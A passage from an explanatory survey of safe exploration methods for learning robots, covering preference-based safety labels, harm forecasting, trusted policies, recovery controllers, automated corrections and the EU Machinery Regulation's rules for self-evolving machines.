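*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes DROPJ, which has a simpler way to choose what a person judges. ReQueST searches for informative sequences, which takes a lot of computation, and has to repeat the search after each round of answers. In DROPJ, a person instead plays in the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately visits unsafe states. The program then shows pairs of clips from this session and asks whether each clip is safe. If both are, it asks which is better.

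The answers become training labels. For example, if the person prefers the first clip only because it makes more progress, its label might be 0.75. If the second clip is unsafe, the label might be 1, which trains the reward model more strongly to rank the safe clip higher. In tests with real users in car-racing games, adding these safety reasons could significantly improve safety, though it sometimes reduced performance or worsened another aspect of safety.

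A ranking is not quite enough to restrict the robot to approved actions, however, because the robot may learn which of two actions is better without learning that neither is acceptable. DROPJ labels a pair of unsafe clips 0.5, the same as a pair of equally good safe clips. A designer could avoid this ambiguity by training a separate model on the yes-or-no answers about safety.

The timing of questions may also affect what people report. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment with a robot that moved around people. Voluntary feedback reflected how safe participants felt more accurately than feedback the system requested. This may be a drawback of methods like ReQueST, which select the questions people answer.

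The safety model in *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicts harm instead of approval. Before a robot arm carries out a short series of movements, a video model generates images of the likely result. A small network then estimates the risk from these images, the current view and the planned commands. If the risk is above a threshold, the arm backs away.

Shan and colleagues trained the network on about 25,000 examples from two simulators and a real arm. They labelled most of the examples automatically, using events such as collisions and dropped objects. The generated images helped most with slips and falls, where they raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for unwanted contact. This supports judging a push by its result rather than its direction.

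The network's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on hazardous and safe movements) was 92.1% on new examples from familiar kinds of task and 75.9% on four tasks it had not trained on. When it controlled the arm in simulation, the share of trials with a hazard fell from 27.0% to 10.8% on familiar tasks, but only from 29.8% to 17.3% on unfamiliar ones. On the real arm, after adaptation with 258 examples that people had checked, it cut the number of hazards in 60 staged trials from 43 to 6.

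General-purpose AI models were less accurate than the small network as substitutes for a human judge. Shan and colleagues gave 300 test questions to ten such models, including GPT-6 Astra, without special training. The best had a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 94.2% for the small network. With more information and an example of each type of hazard, the best general model reached 81.0%.

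### When an inferred approval should count

A cautious designer could accept an inferred approval only when the robot has good reason to be confident in it. One way is to train several networks to predict the person's verdict, as ReQueST does with its labels. If $p_i(s,a)$ is the probability of approval according to network $i$, the robot counts the action as approved when

$$\min_i\, p_i(s,a) \ge \theta$$

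Four predictions of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 would pass a threshold $\theta$ of 0.95. If three were 0.99 and one was 0.40, they would fail, and the robot would treat the action as unapproved.

The threshold should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong action loses $L$ points and a right one gains $G$ points compared with waiting, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of being right is above $L/(L+G)$. With a gain of 4, this is about 0.97 for a loss of 125 and about 0.997 for a loss of 1,250.

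Disagreement between networks can also help the robot decide whether to ask a person. Suppose two networks give one action a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, while all four give another action 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but Reddy and colleagues' measure of disagreement is about 0.37 for the first action and zero for the second. For the first, the existing judgements fit conflicting explanations, and one more answer might settle which is right. For the second, people may differ about the action. Neither action should count as approved, but a question about the first is likely to be more useful.

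The networks can agree and still be wrong, because they learn from the same data. If nobody has judged a push from column 5, all four may confidently predict approval for pushing east there. Reddy and colleagues included questions about novel behaviour partly because a neural network's uncertainty is hard to estimate. A rule that rejected states far from any judged one would not catch this mistake, because the judged state in column 4 is only one square away. The robot needs information about the edge, a prediction of where the cup will land, or an answer about the imagined push.

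The robot should also store the approvals it infers separately from those a person gives. If it treated its own inferences as new evidence, it could extend an approval square by square across the whole table, becoming more confident without any new judgement from a person. If a person answers "Bad" where the robot had inferred approval, the robot should cancel that approval and check others inferred from the same judgements.

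Before leaving the robot alone, the designer could compare its predictions with a person's answers about actions that were not used in training. If 600 randomly chosen inferred approvals included no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 0.5%, which would give the robot at least a 90% chance of getting 20 approvals in a row right. Participants in the 2018 survey rated about 240 actions each, so a few people could check all 600. But the test would have to use states like those the robot will meet alone. WAtcher was less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, so testing it only on familiar ones would have overstated how well it did on the others.

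## Letting the robot explore alone behind other safeguards

Inferring approvals lets a robot do more while alone, but it still can't try an action it doesn't expect people to approve. Other researchers let the robot explore unsupervised and limit the harm with other safeguards. A trusted policy can take over when the robot reaches unfamiliar states, a recovery controller can step in when it gets close to danger, or a program can make the corrections that a human trainer would otherwise make.

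### A trusted policy for unfamiliar states

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) describes an early method of this kind, PI-SRL. It starts from a baseline policy that does the task safely but not very well, such as a hand-written program for parking a car.

The robot first learns to imitate the baseline by storing examples of states and the actions the baseline took in them. When it meets a new state, it looks for the nearest stored one. If that is close enough, the new state counts as known, and the robot repeats the stored action. Otherwise the state counts as unknown, the baseline chooses the action, and the robot stores the new example. García and Fernández set the cut-off distance at the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline is running.

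Letting the baseline take over in unknown states matters even when the robot is only imitating it. García and Fernández recorded 100 episodes of a baseline flying a simulated helicopter, which gave them 600,000 examples, but a program that copied the action from the nearest example kept crashing. Small errors added up and took the helicopter to states unlike any in the recordings. When the baseline could take over in such states, a simulated car learned to park from about 200 stored examples. After 40 to 50 attempts, the car rarely needed the baseline, and it hit nothing in either of the two training runs they show.

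The robot then tries to improve on the baseline by adding a small random change to the stored action in known states. If the stored action is to push a cup 10 cm and the changes have a standard deviation of 1 cm, about 95% of the pushes will be between 8 and 12 cm. If a change takes the robot into an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the robot is back in a known one.

After an episode that earned nearly as much as the best so far, or more, the robot reviews what it tried. It replaces a stored action with the changed one if

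$$r + \gamma V(s') > V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is its estimate of the total future reward from state $s$. Suppose a cup is in a position worth 40 points, and a slightly longer push costs 1 point and moves it to a position worth 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left side is −1 + 45 = 44, so the robot adopts the longer push. It also adds the unknown states from that episode to its store, so the region it knows grows.

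This is nearly the reverse of AMPS, because a PI-SRL robot experiments in familiar states and stops experimenting in unfamiliar ones.

PI-SRL can still cause accidents. García and Fernández say that a robot exploring with incomplete knowledge will inevitably enter unknown regions where it may come to harm. They recommend starting with extremely small random changes and increasing them until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. In a kitchen, this could mean increasing the changes until the robot breaks too many cups. Distance from a stored example is also a crude measure of danger near the edge of a table.

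### Forecasting harm before each action

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a forecast of harm instead of distance. Its algorithm, SOOPER, also needs a trusted policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. The designer gives harmful events a harm score, separate from the reward, and sets a limit $d$ on the expected total score per episode. The trusted policy must stay within this limit in every version of the world that is plausible given the robot's initial information.

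The robot carries out the action its learning policy proposes only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and the trusted policy takes over afterward. If their sum would reach the budget, the trusted policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the budget is 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot has accumulated a cost of 2 by step 5. An action with a forecast cost of 4 brings the total to 2 + 0.59 × 4 = 4.4, so the robot may take it. An action with a forecast cost of 6 brings it to 5.5, so the trusted policy takes over.

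The forecast is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the robot is unsure what will happen next, so an unfamiliar action looks harmful at first. If the action is harmless, the predicted harm falls as the robot learns more about how the world works, and the robot may eventually try it.

Between episodes, the robot trains its policy in a simulator learned from its own experience, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the trusted policy would have taken over, and the robot receives a cautious estimate of the reward the trusted policy would have collected from there. The robot can beat that estimate only by finding a route that yields more reward without triggering a takeover. It also receives a bonus for going where its model is uncertain, because doing so gathers the data it needs to widen its choice of actions.

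Under the method's assumptions, the robot keeps its expected cost within the budget in every episode, with high probability. The researchers also prove that its total shortfall, compared with the best policy that respects the budget, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, with a main term that grows with the square root of that number. If that were the only term, the average shortfall per episode would be ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100. A robot that started with the nine-push route would eventually stop using it, which AMPS can't guarantee.

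However, the budget limits only average harm, so individual accidents can still happen. If a broken cup counts as 1 unit of harm and the budget is 0.05, the robot may break about one cup in every 20 episodes, ignoring discounting. The researchers leave stricter limits on particular dangerous states to future work. The proof also assumes that the robot's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable and that the world changes smoothly, within limits the designer knows, which isn't true at the edge of a table.

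In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the trusted policy under one set of physical conditions and then changed those conditions. SOOPER stayed within its budget in all five tasks and performed about as well as, or better than, any rival method that also stayed within budget.

They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. The trusted policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of the trusted policy and satisfied the safety constraint throughout training. This practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks. The car's results are good evidence that the approach works, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

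### Testing a policy in many possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a different guarantee. Their algorithm randomly draws several models of how the world might work, all consistent with what the robot knows. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that stays within the safety limit, with a margin to spare, in every model. If at least one model is close to reality, the policy will also stay within the limit in the real world.

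The number of models needed depends on how likely each is to be close enough. If that probability is $p$ and the designer accepts a probability $\delta$ that none is close, the number is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, this gives 299 models if $p$ is 1% and 2,995 if $p$ is 0.1%. In the proof, $p$ shrinks exponentially as the number of variables describing the state grows, so the required number of models can become enormous. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice.

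They also handle exploration differently from SOOPER, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Their robot may pursue reward as long as its policy would teach it at least a set amount. Exploration stops when no safe policy would teach it that much, and they prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes. The robot then has a policy close to the best it could reach.

The policy the robot finds may not be the best overall, because this guarantee, like SafeOpt's, covers only what the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. SOOPER's proof has no such restriction, possibly because its robot can start an uncertain route and switch to the trusted policy partway.

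The researchers tested a neural-network version on a similar task with a race car, starting from recorded driving. Over three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed safe. A version that checked only the networks' average prediction, instead of each network's prediction, had higher collision penalties during training.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a robot may enter a new state only if it can also get back to its safe starting region, even when the results of its actions vary. This would suit a household robot pushing unknown objects around a pantry. The method assumes that the robot already knows how likely each result is.

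### Stepping in when danger is close

Some dangers have early signs that are easy to measure. A walking robot usually tips before it falls, so it can explore freely until it starts to tip. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses height and tilt to define a safe region around the robot's normal standing pose. The learning policy controls the robot inside this region. When the robot leaves the region, a separate recovery controller takes over and tries to bring it back. The region starts small and grows steadily during training.

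These interventions can distort what the robot learns. SafeExplorer is based on PPO, a widely used method that directly adjusts a policy to make actions more likely if they tend to lead to high reward. PPO assumes that the policy it is adjusting chose all the actions. Suppose a robot pushes a cup to the edge, a recovery controller pulls the cup back, and the robot then gets it to the goal. Without a correction, PPO would adjust the policy as if it had chosen the pull.

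A common remedy is to weight each action by how likely the learner was to choose it compared with the controller. This fails if the controller always responds to a state with exactly the same movement, because the ratio then has no defined value. Daneshmand and colleagues leave the controller's actions out of the adjustment but keep their consequences in the reward:

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in R]\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

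The left side is the change in the policy's adjustable numbers $w$ that raises the expected reward $J$ fastest. The term $\mathbf{1}[s_t \in R]$ is 1 when the robot is inside the safe region $R$ and 0 outside, and $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of the episode. Changing $w$ can't change what the controller does in a given state, so the controller's steps drop out of the formula. The researchers prove that the estimate is correct on average for the learner and controller working together.

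They also need to know the value of any state in which the controller takes over. In their set-up, the robot earns no reward while recovering. If recovery takes three steps and ends in a state worth 50 points, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the starting state is worth 0.729 × 50, or about 36. If recovery ends on its third step in a fall, with a penalty of 125 points, the starting state is worth 0.81 × −125, or about −101. This calculation is exact only if neither the controller's actions nor their results vary.

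Finally, the robot learns to imitate the controller, but only from recoveries that succeed.

Unlike the AMPS studies, this one counted falls directly. The table gives averages over ten training runs on each of three simulated robots.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction after counting falls while training the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a runner that moves in a flat plane | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
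| Ant, a four-legged walker | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer comparison for someone without a recovery controller, though one controller can serve several training runs. All the falls happened in simulation, and few owners would let a real robot fall 830 times.

The learning correction alone does not explain the improvement, since the runner earned less reward with only that correction than with any other version of the algorithm. Imitating successful recoveries helped most on Ant, which had the least reliable controller. In a check of one training run, that controller completed between 70% and 91% of recoveries. The full method met the researchers' standard for success in all ten Ant runs, while versions without this selective imitation met it in at most two.

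A bad enough controller can be worse than none. In another simulated task, weak controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and kept the robot from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend testing how often a controller succeeds before using it in training.

Some tasks may not need a recovery controller. CPO, a method that tries to keep falls within a set limit, averaged 17 falls on the runner and 838 on Ant, about as few as SafeExplorer. But it earned much less reward on Ant and fell more than 37,000 times on Go1.

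For cups, the controller has to step in before the last push, so the safe region would have to end at least one push from the edge. In the 2018 task, this would put the goal square outside the region, so the robot could not make the last push itself.

### Replacing the person who corrects the robot

In some real-robot training, a person watches throughout and steers the arm by remote control whenever it gets stuck or starts to go wrong. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined when people intervened in this kind of training with a system called HIL-SERL. They stepped in when the arm hovered around one spot, kept moving away from its target, or risked hitting an obstacle. The arm could also jam against the target. The researchers replaced the person with AutoSERL, a set of rules that corrects the arm by comparing its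 movements with one recorded demonstration.

The program moves a window along the recorded path, one point at each time step. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the program steers it to within 5 mm of that point, unless the point lies behind the arm on the path, because going back would undo progress. If the arm hardly advances for 20 steps near the target, the program returns it to a safe point and replays the recorded movement up to contact. Once the robot completes the task in an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening altogether.

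Liu and colleagues tested this on two real robot arms and six tasks. The table shows how many minutes of training each system needed before the robot succeeded in all 50 test attempts with AutoSERL's corrections switched off. The last column shows how many times SERL, the same learning system without corrections, succeeded after the same amount of training as AutoSERL. Both comparison systems started with 20 demonstrations.

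| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL, with a person correcting | SERL successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 min | 6 min | 20 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 |
| Opening a drawer with a hook | 45 min | 45 min | 0 |

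The robot can also do better than its demonstration. Liu and colleagues deliberately recorded an inefficient way of inserting the plug, which took 99 steps. The first policy to succeed in all 50 tests took 54 steps.

The robot learns well only if the program eventually stops correcting it. When the researchers left the corrections on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, apparently because the robot came to depend on them. The safeguards also depend on each other. When the program guided the arm along the path but could not free it from jams, the robot learned less well than with no corrections at all, because the guidance sometimes led it into positions where it was likely to get stuck.

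AutoSERL does not yet let a robot learn with nobody present, because people still had to mark successes by hand to provide the reward. The researchers did not report whether there were any collisions or damage, so the results are evidence about efficiency more than safety. The recorded path avoids obstacles only where they stood during the demonstration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single path gives the program little help with different kinds of failure. The object started in the same position each time, except in a plug-insertion test that varied its position by up to 3 cm.

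### How the safeguards compare

The table sets these methods beside the approved-action restriction. The guarantees hold only under the assumptions described above.

| Method | What must be known beforehand | What the robot may do alone | What is guaranteed | Can it leave a poor policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-action restriction (AMPS) | Nothing at first; people approve actions while they watch | Choose among approved actions, or explore where there are none | It takes no unapproved action in a state that has an approved one | Only by switching to another approved action |
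| PI-SRL | A safe baseline policy | Make small changes to familiar actions | Nothing once it starts exploring | Yes, in small steps |
| SOOPER | A trusted policy and limits on how the world can behave | Take any action whose forecast harm fits the budget | Expected harm stays within budget in every episode, with high probability | Yes, with a proof that it approaches the best safe policy |
| Sampling-based method | A safe starting policy and a limit on the model's error | Follow a policy that stays within budget in every sampled model | Expected harm stays within budget, with high probability, and exploration ends | Yes, but the proof covers only policies it can reach through safe ones |
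| SafeExplorer | A recovery controller and a safe region | Explore inside the region | No limit on falls | Yes, but without a proof that it finds the best |
| AutoSERL | One demonstration with two recovery points | Explore near the demonstrated path, then without corrections | Nothing | Yes, as it did in the plug task |

The alternatives give the robot more room to improve, but someone must first supply a good controller, model or demonstration. AMPS can start without any of these, which helps in a home with unusual furniture or fragile objects that no manufacturer has planned for. Pressing "Good" would also be much easier for a family than writing a recovery controller.

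A designer could also combine the approaches by using a human-approved route as the trusted policy. The approved pushes cover only the squares on that route, so the robot would have to keep the cup on those squares. It could do this by trying an unapproved push only if it expects the cup to land on another square of the route.

Even this small amount of freedom could shorten the nine-push route. Suppose the route is two pushes north, one east and two south, then four more to the goal. A single push east from the start would take the cup to the same square as the first five. The robot could find this shortcut alone, reducing the route to five pushes. If the cup slipped off the route, the robot could stop and signal for attention.

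None of these experiments left a physical robot to learn entirely by itself. Vignola and colleagues say their method effectively needs someone to reset the robot after each episode, and SOOPER's developers list learning without resets as an unsolved problem. So if a cup ended up out of the robot's reach, the learning would stop, whichever safeguard was in use.

### What European law will require

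In the European Union, manufacturers will have to consider how a machine may change after they sell it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. As corrected in July 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements for design and construction.

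The regulation calls a machine "self-evolving" if its behaviour or logic can change in this way. CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, explains in its summary *The new machinery regulation is published* that the risk assessment for such machines must cover their behaviour after they go on the market, with particular attention to the space they move in and the tasks they perform. Manufacturers must also store data each time safety software makes a decision.

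If the regulation covers a learning robot, the manufacturer would therefore have to assess what the robot could learn to do, as well as what it does when new. Limits on space and tasks do not require a person to approve each action. Within a fixed area, a manufacturer could let the robot explore or restrict it to approved actions. The stored data could show how often a trusted policy or recovery controller had to take over while nobody was watching.

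According to a summary from the European Parliament, an independent assessment is also compulsory for safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and for machinery with such systems built in. SOOPER's forecast of harm would probably need one, because it changes as the robot learns and determines when the trusted policy takes over. A recovery controller with fixed rules probably would not, even if the robot it protects keeps learning.
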